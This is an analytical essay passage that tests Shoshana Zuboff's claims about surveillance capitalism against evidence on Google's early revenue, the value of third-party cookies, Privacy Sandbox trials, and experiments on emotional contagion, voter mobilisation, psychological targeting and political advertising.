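Zuboff writes that prediction products reduce customers' risk by advising them where and when to place their bets. In the search auction, advertisers choose their keywords and bids in advance, and Google uses the prediction to decide whose advertisement to show. Paying by the click protects advertisers from paying for advertisements that everyone ignores, but this protection comes from the payment rule rather than from the prediction. They still risk paying for clicks that don't lead to a purchase.

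Zuboff's description of advertisers as buyers of predictions works better when they pay for views. They then bear the risk that nobody clicks, and they are paying partly for a good forecast of who will respond. Google (2002) kept selling its premium advertisements per thousand views when it introduced pay-per-click pricing in its self-service programme. Zuboff could also point out that advertisers who pay per click on a search page pay for the prediction indirectly, as a car buyer pays for the engineering, but they are still buying clicks.

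"Futures" is therefore a metaphor. It conveys that the price depends on a guess about people who have no part in the deal, but the rent of a shop on a busy corner depends on the same kind of guess, since it is high because the landlord and the tenant both expect many people to walk past. A market that literally traded in predictions would sell the probability itself, for example to an insurer who wanted to know how likely someone was to crash a car.

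### Are users on one side of the market?

Economists usually describe Google as a *two-sided market*, in which one firm serves two groups and may charge one of them nothing. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, who developed much of the theory, define a market as two-sided if the firm can change how much business it does by charging one group more and the other less while keeping the total charge the same.

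An online newspaper shows why the price for one group may be zero. Suppose it can attract 100,000 readers at $1 a month or 400,000 for nothing, and advertisers pay it 50 cents a month for each reader. It would earn $150,000 a month by charging readers, with $100,000 coming from them and $50,000 from advertisers, but $200,000 from advertisers alone if it were free. The newspaper needs no personal data to make this decision, only a good estimate of how many readers it would lose by charging.

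Zuboff rejects the description of Google as a two-sided market because she thinks it has a market relationship only with advertisers. If users are a source of raw material, calling them one side of a market makes the taking of their data look like an exchange.

Zuboff has a good point about the secrecy of data collection. A newspaper that raises its price loses readers, but a search engine can take more data without losing users if they don't know about it. The simplest models of two-sided markets assume that users and advertisers both know the terms. But economists also study hidden prices and misleading contracts, so hidden collection is a reason to extend the theory rather than reject it.

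Two-sided market theory also explains why Google has to offer people something they want, as a newspaper does, which Zuboff's image of raw material leaves out. Google can sell search advertisements only while people keep searching, and old search logs wouldn't help if nobody visited. The theory accounts for the free service, and Zuboff explains why a company might want to know more about its users. The two accounts are compatible, although only hers treats collecting this data as a wrong.

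### Where Google's early money came from

Edelman and colleagues trace the search auction to GoTo, not Google. In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture and then bought by Yahoo, began letting advertisers bid for search words and pay by the click. It ranked advertisers by bid alone and charged each one its full bid, which made prices unstable. An advertiser who saw a rival bid $2.01 would offer $2.02, the rival would answer with $2.03, and both had reason to buy software that updated their bids continually. But the system was easy to use and soon supplied advertisements to Yahoo and MSN. The auction relied on the words people typed and what advertisers would pay for them.

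Google opened AdWords, its self-service programme, in October 2000. According to Internet News' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000), it sold text advertisements tied to search words at $10 to $15 per thousand views, alongside an existing premium keyword programme. Google's 2005 annual report gives a net profit of $7 million for 2001 on revenue of $86 million. Investors may well have been impatient, as Zuboff says, but Google's small keyword business was already making money.

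In February 2002 Google launched AdWords Select, in which advertisers paid by the click and Google ranked their ads by bid and click rate combined. It charged each advertiser only the minimum needed to keep its place, which removed most of the reason for the bidding wars seen on GoTo. Google's revenue rose fivefold that year, to $440 million, and then to $1.5 billion in 2003 and $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff counts the records behind the click rates as behavioural surplus, but Google's announcement described the click rate as a measure of how well an advertisement performed, not as information about a person. Google also explained the ranking method publicly, in a press release.

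Zuboff's best evidence that Google wanted to know about individuals is the patent application from 2003. Its European counterpart, *Generating User Information for Use in Targeted Advertising* (2006), gives the original filing date as 31 December 2003. The method combines known and inferred information about a user in a profile. A related patent by Bharat, Lawrence and colleagues, *Serving advertisements using user request information and user information* (2013), covers the next step, scoring advertisements by both the search and what the company knows about the user. With both methods, the 4 per cent would become a figure for this particular woman. But by the filing date, Google's annual revenue had already grown seventeenfold in two years. The invention can explain this growth only if Google used it before applying for the patent.

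Google said for years that it did not sell advertising this way. In early 2004 it was promoting "keyword targeting" to advertisers. In 2007 Susan Wojcicki, a vice-president in charge of advertising products, told reporters that the company had stayed out of behavioural targeting, according to a Reuters story in the NZ Herald. Google was testing whether to show advertisements related to Italian weather to someone who searched for "Italy vacation" and then "weather", but Wojcicki said of the test, "Nothing is stored, nothing is remembered." She added that someone who searches for video games may be a grandmother looking for a present.

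In August 2008, Google told a US congressional committee that it chose advertisements on Google.com without using people's browsing history or demographic profiles (Google, 2008). It also said that it didn't combine data from different products to choose advertisements, and that the vast majority of its revenue came from three products that matched advertisements to a search or a page.

Google had an obvious interest in playing down what it did when it answered questions about privacy. In November 2007 it was already testing cookies that let it recognise an individual browser, and it offered people a way to opt out. Two weeks after the letter to Congress, Boulton (2008) reported in *Source Challenges Google's Behavioral Advertising Position* that, according to his source, Google had admitted to condoning behavioural targeting on its network of partner sites. The source's claim is a reason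 to doubt the letter's account of the partner sites, but it did not concern Google's own search pages.

In March 2009, Google launched "interest-based" advertising on YouTube and its partner sites. Google's *Making ads more interesting* (2009) says the company would assign categories such as sports or gardening to a browser based on the pages someone visited. An online sports shop could also show its past visitors a discount on running shoes when they went to other sites. Google explained that a search word or a page sometimes reveals too little. Saylor Academy's *Profiling and Privacy* gives the example of a news story about North Korean nuclear tests, which gives an advertiser no idea what its readers might buy. Google was following specialists such as Revenue Science and TACODA, which, according to ClickZ, had been developing behavioural targeting for several years.

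Google has never published a breakdown of its early revenue by searches, pages and profiles, but the published figures limit how much could have depended on profiles. In 2004 revenue from Google's own sites, overwhelmingly from search advertisements, doubled from $792 million to about $1.6 billion, half of the total. The other half came from partner sites, including some from searches on partners such as AOL. So even if Google had secretly used profiles for every advertisement on its partners' ordinary web pages, this would have affected less than half of its revenue. Partners also kept much of the revenue from their sites. Computerworld reported that they took $378 million of Google's $1.03 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2004, so Zuboff's "surveillance dividend" includes a lot of money that Google passed on to others.

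Yahoo's revenue shows that a company could build a business worth billions on search words alone, without using click rates. Edelman and colleagues report that Yahoo still ranked advertisers only by bid in 2006. Its total revenue in 2005 was $5.26 billion, and observers believed that more than half came from keyword auctions, which would mean at least $2.6 billion. Google earned about $6 billion from its auctions that year. Some of the difference must come from Google's use of click rates and some from its larger number of searches, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

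Google's growth up to 2004 therefore came mostly from the searches themselves, with substantial help from pooled click rates and from advertisements matched to the content of web pages. There is no good evidence that personal profiles contributed much. Zuboff describes a company that studies individuals and sells access to them based on what it infers. That description fits Google after 2009 much better than it fits Google in the years whose revenue she uses as evidence.

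## How much does personal data add to advertising revenue?

If a company's profit comes from what it knows about individuals, it should lose a lot of money without that knowledge. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly by switching off *third-party cookies*. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise the browser later. A third-party cookie belongs to another company whose advertisement or button appears on the page. Because the same company appears on thousands of sites, it can follow a reader from one to the next. Without the cookie, an advertiser can still see that someone is reading about marathons, but not that she looked at running shoes yesterday.

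### What websites lose

The best-known figure comes from Google. Between May and August 2019, it turned off personalised advertising for a small, randomly chosen group of visitors to websites that sell advertising space through its Ad Manager service. *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (2019), by Google engineers Ravichandran and Korula, reports that the 500 largest publishers earned 52 per cent less on average from this group than from a control group. The median loss was 64 per cent, and news sites lost 62 per cent on average.

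Google had an interest in a high figure, since it takes a share of the advertising money and rival browsers were already restricting cookies. Several large publishers told Digiday, a trade magazine, that people were misapplying the result. But the random assignment is a strength, and an academic study found the same figure. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) used transaction data from an advertising exchange to study Americans who had opted out of behavioural advertising through AdChoices, an industry scheme. Publishers earned 52 per cent less from them, according to INFORMS's *Researchers Find that Cookies Increase Ad Revenue for Online Publishers*. However, these people accounted for only 0.23 per cent of American ad views, and people who opt out may also be less likely to click or buy.

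Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019) got a very different answer in *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues*. They examined millions of advertisements from a single publisher, which according to MediaPost appeared during one week of May 2016, and found that the cookie made a difference of only about 4 per cent to the publisher's revenue.

Ravichandran and Korula replied that one publisher may not be typical, and that a study has to control for many variables, some of which depend on cookies themselves. Suppose a shoe shop pays $4 per thousand views to reach readers it recognises, while a soft-drink company pays $2 to reach anybody. The cookie has doubled the price by attracting the shop. A study that compared only advertisements from the same company would miss this increase. But without any controls, differences between people who have a cookie and people who don't may look like effects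 of the cookie.

*The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (Laub, Miller and Skiera, 2023), a study funded by the European Research Council, analysed 42 million ad views from 111 publishers. Garrett Johnson, an economist at Boston University, lists it and Marotta's study as the two that found smaller effects. His lecture slides, *The Economics of PEAT*, report that in most of the other studies, being able to identify the user doubles or triples advertising revenue. Later randomised tests suggest that Marotta's 4 per cent is an outlier, but also that revenue losses are well below Google's 52 per cent.

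### Who gets the money

An advertiser's payment passes through several companies before it reaches a website. Some of these intermediaries sort readers into audiences, and an advertiser pays them less when it can't recognise readers. Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues* that publishers may therefore not bear the whole of a fall in advertisers' prices. Suppose an advertiser pays $10 for a thousand views by readers it recognises, and intermediaries keep $6. For a thousand views by strangers, it pays $5 and they keep $2. Using cookies to recognise readers then doubles what the advertiser pays but raises the website's income only from $3 to $4.

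Intermediaries can take a large share of what advertisers spend. According to the EFF, a digital-rights group, Guardian staff bought advertisements in their own newspaper in 2016 and found that it received as little as 30 per cent of the money. The intermediaries' share can't explain the difference between Marotta's result and Google's, because both measured what publishers received. It may help explain why advertising companies defend tracking more eagerly than some publishers do.

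The best evidence of personal data's value to advertisers comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. For *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2025), Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers. Two of the four authors worked at Meta when the University of Chicago's BFI published a summary, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022). *Offsite data* is information about what people do outside Meta's own apps. In BFI's example, someone buys shoes elsewhere on the web, and Facebook shows the same shoes to another user its algorithm classes as similar.

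The experiment counted *incremental* customers, those who would not have bought without the advertisement. Wernerfelt and colleagues estimated that the median cost of winning one was $38.16 with offsite data and $49.93 without it, an increase of 31 per cent. At those costs, losing the data means that $1,000 buys 20 incremental customers instead of 26, and small advertisers are hurt most.

Meta's loss could be larger or smaller than this, because a shop that gets fewer customers for its money might cut its budget or spend more to make up the difference. Facebook also kept its data on people's behaviour on Facebook, so the experiment measures what outside data adds to an already detailed profile.

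### One person's cookie and everybody's

Experiments that remove cookies from a small group of readers can also overstate how much cookies add to websites' total revenue, because advertisers may shift their spending to other readers. Suppose advertisers spend $100 on 100 readers, or $1 each. When one reader loses his cookie, they spend only 50 cents on him and spread the other 50 cents over the remaining 99. The experiment shows a loss of about 50 per cent, although the websites' total revenue hasn't changed.

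If all 100 readers lose their cookies, advertisers have no recognisable readers to move the money to. They may keep spending $100, because they still need customers and their competitors face the same problem. Or they may decide that websites are no longer worth it and buy more search or television advertising instead. The total loss could therefore be smaller or larger than the loss measured in the experiment. Ravichandran and Korula acknowledge that they measured only the direct effect and that advertisers might shift their budgets.

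### What happened when Apple stopped the tracking

Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy, introduced in April 2021, came closer to a full-scale test. It requires iPhone apps to ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused, which cut off much of the data Facebook had been receiving about purchases in other apps.

*Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (2024) compares two kinds of Facebook advertisement from the same advertisers. One kind targets people likely to buy, so Facebook needs to learn who has bought something on the advertiser's own site. The other targets people likely to click, and Facebook can observe clicks itself. After Apple's change, click-through rates for the first kind fell by 37.1 per cent relative to the second.

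Prices fell by less, according to two estimates that Kircher and colleagues cite. One puts the drop in app developers' revenue per ad view at 20 per cent, and the other, based on Facebook's own price estimates, puts the drop in ad prices at 10 per cent. They also cite a study that found no clear effect on the development of new apps.

Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year, or roughly 8 per cent of its 2021 revenue of $118 billion. Revenue slipped to $117 billion in 2022, but a weak advertising market and competition from TikTok also contributed. In 2023 it rose to $135 billion, with Apple's changes still in force. Offsite data was worth billions to Meta, but the company soon grew again after losing a large part of it.

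Kircher and colleagues studied the effect of Apple's decision in September 2020 to block third-party cookies in every iPhone browser. They compared iPhone users with Android users, whose cookies still worked, using 100,000 randomly selected ad views a month from an advertising firm that works with thousands of American websites. The price of ad space on iPhones stayed below the Android price until June 2021, when the two were roughly level again. Over the year after the block, the average website lost only 1.2 per cent of its revenue per ad view on iPhones, although larger sites lost more.

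Desktop prices rose by 3.7 per cent over the same period, as one would expect if advertisers moved their money to where they could still recognise people. This increase was temporary too. The figures cover price per view, not total revenue, but they show that a loss measured in the first few months can largely disappear.

The recovery may have come from advertising companies finding other ways to track people, such as *fingerprinting*, which identifies a device by its combination of settings. Kircher and colleagues think this is more likely than the alternative, that advertisers had never needed the cookies much. If they are right, the industry wanted the data enough to find another way to get it. The recovery also came about two months after App Tracking Transparency began, so advertisers moving money out of iPhone apps may have helped to raise prices in iPhone browsers.

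Children's media give some idea of what happens when advertisers can't get around a restriction. Kircher and colleagues cite research showing that YouTube creators produced considerably less content for children after YouTube stopped targeting advertisements on children's videos. They argue that advertisers had no other way to target children and no unprotected group of children to target instead. The ban covered only one audience, though, and a toy company could still advertise to parents.

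### Google's retreat on Chrome

Google spent six years preparing to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, the most widely used browser. In August 2019 it launched the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools to replace some of the cookies' functions. Chrome would sort a person's browsing into topics, such as cats or hockey, and share a few of them with advertisers. It would also run some advertising auctions on the person's device and send advertisers deliberately imprecise reports of their sales.

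Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared that Google would keep its own ability to track people while its competitors lost theirs. In February 2022 Google accepted the regulator's oversight of the project. In early 2024 it set up a test with three randomly chosen groups of Chrome users. One group kept cookies, another had only the Sandbox tools, and the smallest had neither.

Google (2024) published results for two of its services that sell ad space on other companies' websites. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) examined more than 200 million ad views on over 5,000 websites that use Raptive, an advertising management firm. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation funded the study.

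| Websites | Revenue without cookies | Revenue with the Sandbox instead |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ad Manager | −34% | −20% |
| Google AdSense | −21% | −18% |
| Raptive (Gu and colleagues) | −29% | −28% |

Some people in the first group already had no third-party cookies. For views that did have them, the loss was 35.3 per cent, according to Stronach's *Study* in the trade magazine MediaCat. The paper has since appeared in the journal PNAS. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* gives a loss of about 66 per cent for the European Union. The Sandbox recovered so little partly because few companies had adopted it and it made advertisements load more slowly.

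The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) draws on results from Google and about twenty other testers. It estimates that publishers lose around 30 per cent of their advertising revenue per view, even with the Sandbox. This is a fairly solid estimate of the effect of removing cookies for a small group of Chrome users. It is well below Google's 2019 figure of 52 per cent, perhaps because websites and advertisers had learned to rely more on other data, although the two samples also differ.

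The same test shows that clicks can be a misleading measure of an advertisement's effect. Johnson and his co-authors looked at more than 2,000 advertisers that used *retargeting*, which shows people products from shops they have already visited. Without cookies, clicks fell by 88 per cent and purchases that began with a click fell by 89 per cent. But customers' purchases and other responses from all sources fell by only about 4 per cent.

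Retargeting was one of many ways these shops found customers, and some people who clicked would have come back to buy the shoes anyway. Johnson calls the estimate imprecise, but an advertiser who judged cookies by clicks alone would think almost all its retargeting business depended on them, while one who looked at total sales would see a modest loss.

Google gave up the plan in stages, described in the CMA's (2025) decision to end its oversight. In July 2024 Google said it would keep the cookies and ask users whether they wanted them. In April 2025 it decided not to ask, and in October 2025 it retired most of the Sandbox's advertising tools. The Boston University researchers say their findings and other studies informed Google's decision to abandon the replacement. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) reports that advertising companies still prefer ordinary cookies, and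 that Google's DoubleClick uses them on about 55 per cent of the websites where it is present.

### What users gain or lose

Companies often defend tracking by saying that people prefer relevant advertisements. Google's 2019 experiment offers some support, since people who saw non-personalised advertisements clicked to close them 21 per cent more often. But the experiment only compared personalised with non-personalised advertisements, and most people who dislike an advertisement ignore it rather than close it.

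Facebook has also run an experiment in which a random group of users sees no advertisements. Nine years after it began, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Meta, asked 53,166 users, some with advertisements and some without, how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. Some of the offers were real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* reports a median of about $32 and no significant difference between the two groups. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of about $3.

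The advertisements may bother people very little, or their usefulness may make up for the annoyance. The experiment's results fit both explanations, and it didn't compare targeted advertisements with untargeted ones. It also provides little evidence about Zuboff's main complaint, because Facebook presumably recorded the behaviour of both groups, and people can't put a price on inferences they know nothing about.

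### Which companies depend on tracking

Retargeting firms depend on personal data most, because their whole service is recognising people who have already visited a shop. Criteo, one of the largest, estimated that publishers would lose 60 per cent of their advertising revenue if Google's Privacy Sandbox replaced cookies, according to Digiday. Independent websites are the next most dependent, because a bank has no reason to pay for space beside a lasagne recipe unless it can recognise the reader as someone who has been comparing mortgages.

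Google's own services depend much less on tracking. In the tests that the CMA reviewed, replacing cookies with the Sandbox's sales reports reduced YouTube's revenue by 10 to 20 per cent and Google Search's by zero to 10 per cent. Even a search for running shoes brings in a little less, because the shoe company bids less when it can't tell as well whether a click led to a sale.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 2024 revenue of about $198 billion from search advertising, $36 billion from YouTube advertisements and $30 billion from partner sites. Applying the CMA's ranges to the first two and a 30 per cent loss to the third gives a total loss of $13 billion to $36 billion, or 5 to 14 per cent of Google's advertising revenue. This rough calculation assumes that every browser would be affected like Chrome, although Safari and Firefox already block most of these cookies, and it leaves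 out any later changes in advertisers' budgets. Google would also lose less profit than revenue from partner sites, since it passes on much of that money.

Zuboff could fairly object that none of these tests removed all of the behavioural surplus, as she defines it. Google kept its records of what people search for and watch, and Meta kept its records of what they do on Facebook and Instagram. Both companies use this *first-party data* to choose advertisements, and together it could be worth far more than cookies. The tests measure only the value of tracking people on other companies' sites and apps, which is also the tracking that people find hardest to see or avoid.

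The numbers suggest that that part of the data is not the main source of the largest companies' profits, but the companies may still have good reason to collect it. Five per cent of Google's advertising revenue is $13 billion a year, which would pay for a great deal of tracking. Meta has expanded its use of such data since Apple's change. According to EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*, it now uses data from other businesses to choose posts and inform its AI's answers as well as to target advertisements.

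This is a problem for Zuboff's remedy. A ban on tracking across sites would cost a small website with no other way of knowing its readers perhaps a third of its advertising revenue, but would cost Google Search a much smaller share. Some of the small website's lost revenue might go to Google. To reduce the power of the largest companies, governments would also have to limit what those companies do with the data they collect on their own services.

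## Can firms turn prediction into control of behaviour?

Websites earn more from readers whom advertisers can recognise, but this doesn't show that advertisers control those readers' behaviour. A shoe company may pay extra to reach someone because she is already looking for shoes. In her account of economies of action, Zuboff makes the much stronger claim that companies now shape behaviour outside people's awareness, with "unprecedented accuracy, intimacy, and effectiveness", until the result they sell is close to guaranteed.

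Much of Zuboff's evidence comes from people who build these systems. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that even if the technology works on only 5 per cent of people, those people do something they would not otherwise have done. A software engineer described "treatments" that select good behaviours. Neither quotation includes a comparison with similar people whom the company left alone, which is needed to know how much behaviour the company caused. Even if the 5 per cent figure is right, a technology that works on so few people does not come close to guaranteeing behaviour.

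Doctorow (2020), in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, replies that Zuboff rightly distrusts what technology companies say about themselves but believes their sales claims. Facebook tells advertisers that it can change what people do, but advertisers may pay because they are mistaken or have no alternative. In a summary on Boing Boing (2020), he mocks the idea that big data produced a "mind-control ray".

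Doctorow thinks companies mostly find people who are already receptive. A nappy seller does well outside a maternity ward, and Facebook helps sellers of every product and supporters of every political cause reach receptive people in a similar way. Companies also help swindlers find desperate people, for example by advertising payday loans to those in debt. He accepts that some tricks, such as a countdown timer on a checkout page, bypass people's judgement, but says most people soon get used to them. Zynga, which made the Facebook game FarmVille, lost half its users within two years of its peak. If far fewer than 1 per cent of people buy something after seeing an advertisement, tripling that rate may still leave it below 1 per cent.

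Doctorow suggests that companies may need more and more data because each method of influencing people stops working, whereas Zuboff takes their demand for data as a sign of its value. But he argues mainly from examples, so his account needs testing as much as hers does.

### Facebook's experiments on its users

Zuboff cites an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 people, without telling them, for a week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe it in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Facebook showed one group of users fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and another group fewer that contained negative words. It hid a similar share of posts at random from two control groups. The researchers then used software to count the emotional words in users' own posts.

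People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words in every ten thousand. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest of these differences was a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary.

PsyPost's *Facebook emotions can be viral but aren't very contagious* objects that copied text or sarcasm could produce such a small change. Sarcasm is unlikely to explain it, since it should be about equally common in both groups. Copying is a better explanation, because someone who reads "happy birthday" less often may write it less often without feeling any sadder. The experiment is good evidence that Facebook can slightly change what people write, but weak evidence that it can change how they feel.

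In the same study, people who were shown fewer positive posts also wrote about 3 per cent fewer words in total, a much larger change than the one in their choice of words. This drop may matter more to a company that depends on user activity.

In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, worried that Facebook might not have obtained informed consent or let people opt out. That criticism holds however small the effect was. But Facebook used each user's ID number, rather than a psychological profile, to determine how many emotional posts to hide, so the experiment didn't depend on knowing individual users.

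Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, tested whether Facebook messages could affect voting. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message encouraging them to vote. The message included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. About 611,000 people saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers checked 6.3 million users against public voting records.

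Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with their friends' faces than among people who saw nothing. The message without the faces made no difference. Bond and colleagues estimate that the experiment brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. The second figure is less certain, because it comes from multiplying a tiny effect per friendship by a very large number of friendships.

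In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08 per cent with the messages and 73.91 per cent without them, a gap that could be due to chance. When they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 percentage points and was just distinguishable from zero. They estimated a total of 270,000 extra votes.

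If the estimates are taken at face value, the message got about one person in 250 to vote in 2010 and one in 400 in 2012, not counting any effect on their friends. Facebook needed to know who people's friends were and which of them had voted. It didn't need to find anyone's psychological weak spot, and it put the message in plain view at the top of the page.

### Advertisements matched to personality

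*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the strongest evidence that psychological profiles help advertisers persuade people. The researchers used people's Facebook likes as a clue to their personality. Liking "Making People Laugh", for example, tends to go with extraversion, and liking the science-fiction series "Stargate" with introversion. For a British beauty retailer, they wrote one set of advertisements for extraverted women and another for introverted women, and showed both sets to both groups.

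| Advertisement and audience | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 women | Cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted ad, introverted women | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 | £7.80 |
| Introverted ad, extraverted women | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 | £10.41 |
| Extraverted ad, extraverted women | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 | £8.32 |
| Extraverted ad, introverted women | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 | £15.93 |

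Women who saw an advertisement matched to their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw one written for the opposite personality. That difference could easily decide whether a campaign makes money, although it amounted to about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. Matching made no difference to clicks. The comparison is also limited because a competent advertiser might not have used the mismatched advertisements anyway.

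In another experiment, Matz and colleagues compared a company's usual advertisement for a puzzle game with one tailored to the game's likely players, who tended to be introverted. The tailored advertisement ("Phew! Hard day?") led 0.37 per cent of people to install the game, against 0.32 per cent for the usual one ("Ready? FIRE!"), a difference of one installation for every 2,000 people.

Dean Eckles and two other researchers objected that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random, because its software shows an advertisement to the people it predicts will respond. If the quiet advertisement sells best to women in their forties and the lively one to students, the software will show them to different women within the same audience, and a difference in sales may come from age rather than from the match with personality. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agree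 that this can distort field studies in general, but argue that it is very unlikely to explain their pattern of results.

The objection applies to much of what advertisers believe. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) warns that platforms' own tests comparing advertisements don't support causal conclusions the way a randomised experiment does. The software that predicts who will respond makes it harder to tell whether the advertisement persuaded them. The matching effect is plausible, since it appeared for both kinds of advertisement, but its true size could be smaller or larger.

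### What did Cambridge Analytica achieve?

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, told politicians it could do something similar with voters. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's "Nuclear Bomb" Moment?* recounts the Guardian's 2018 interview with Christopher Wylie, a former employee. According to the newspaper, the company took data from Facebook and built psychological profiles of 230 million Americans. Cambridge Analytica worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted of swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities.

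*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* quotes a British parliamentary committee as saying that relentless targeting of people's fears and prejudices contributed to a "democratic crisis". The committee was judging the practice, not measuring its effect on votes, and nobody has published a controlled test of whether the targeting it described changed any.

Britain's information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, examined Cambridge Analytica's files and reported to Parliament in October 2020. She found that the company had mostly used familiar methods and widely available technology, that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its original sample, and that some of its own staff doubted them. Her findings support Zuboff's earlier statement that the company merely borrowed the industry's standard methods, but they also suggest that it claimed more than it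 achieved, as Doctorow would expect.

Michal Kosinski, one of Matz's co-authors, who never worked for Cambridge Analytica, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that their research confirmed that psychological targeting was effective "as a tool of digital mass persuasion". But their experiments tested ads for cosmetics and games, and people are usually much more attached to a political party than to products like these.

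*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) found that people judged political advertisements more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality, even after a warning that they were being targeted. This counts against the idea that targeting works only while it is secret. Disclosure may therefore not protect people much, although people can judge an advertisement persuasive without changing their vote.

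### What advertisers get for their money

If companies could guarantee behaviour, advertisers should easily see the results. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) tested this at eBay in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. When eBay stopped advertising on searches for its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, nearly all the people who would have clicked on the advertisements arrived through the free link instead. eBay then switched off its other Google search advertisements in randomly chosen American regions, and sales there barely changed.

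The advertisements brought in some new and occasional customers. But eBay spent most of the money on regular customers who would have come anyway, and their purchases had made the advertising look highly profitable. A little-known shop would probably lose more by switching off its advertisements, because fewer people would find it without them.

Many companies couldn't get a reliable result from a test like eBay's. Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large advertising experiments in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* and found that most gave very imprecise estimates of profit, because purchases vary enormously from one person to the next.

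Suppose a shop's customers spend $7 each on average over a few weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, because most spend nothing and a few spend hundreds. Advertising costs 14 cents a person and the shop keeps half of each sale as profit, so the advertising breaks even if it raises average spending by 28 cents. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase that small, the shop needs to compare more than a million people who see the advertising with as many who don't.

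Doctorow is therefore right that large advertising budgets don't prove that advertising works, since companies can go on paying for years without knowing whether it does. The same uncertainty makes it hard to prove that an advertisement failed. Pooling results from thousands of companies gives a clearer answer. In the offsite-data experiment, Meta's advertisers typically paid about $38 for each customer they wouldn't have gained without the ads, so advertising does cause purchases. But if a thousand views cost $10, that is about 3,800 views for each additional customer.

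Some of the value that personal data adds to advertising must come from finding the right people rather than influencing them more strongly. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension. For some of them, it replaced targeted advertisements with untargeted ones, and clicks fell sharply. This fits Doctorow's example of a nappy seller, who finds more buyers in a maternity ward than elsewhere. Similarly, a runner is more likely than other people to click on an advertisement for running shoes, and to be persuaded by it, because she already runs.

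### An election without political advertisements

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the influence of political advertisers, supposedly the most dangerous customers of this business. For the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen users with other advertisements. The sample included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, but the academics controlled the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication.

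Removing all political advertisements had no detectable effect on what people knew, how polarised they were, whether they voted, whom they voted for or how much they gave to campaigns. A separate group on Facebook lost only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters or visitors to their websites. This group saw about one presidential advertisement every two weeks, compared with almost five a week in the control group. Its members voted slightly more for Trump, but Allcott and colleagues attributed this to chance, because the result was not statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Removing all political advertisements also had no such effect.

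The campaigns weren't mainly using their data to convert people. Democrats and Republicans mostly saw advertisements from their own party, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than decided voters. Forty-six per cent of the presidential advertisements asked for donations, and only 26 per cent tried to persuade.

The experiment could have missed effects large enough to matter in a close race. Its results rule out only changes larger than about 0.7 percentage points in turnout and about 2.7 points in Trump's margin over Joe Biden. An effect on turnout as large as that of Facebook's 2010 voting message could therefore have gone undetected. The evidence on opinions is stronger, since any effect on how favourably people saw Trump must have been tiny. The experiment also covered only the final weeks of an intensely polarised campaign, when few people were still open to persuasion.

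Advertising that changes hardly anyone's mind can still be worth buying if it is cheap enough. The Cato Institute's brief on the experiment reports that $1,000 of extra advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who switched sides. The true figure could be zero. At the upper limit, however, $1 million would gain 30,000 votes, and Biden won Georgia by fewer than 12,000.

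### Arguments written by language models

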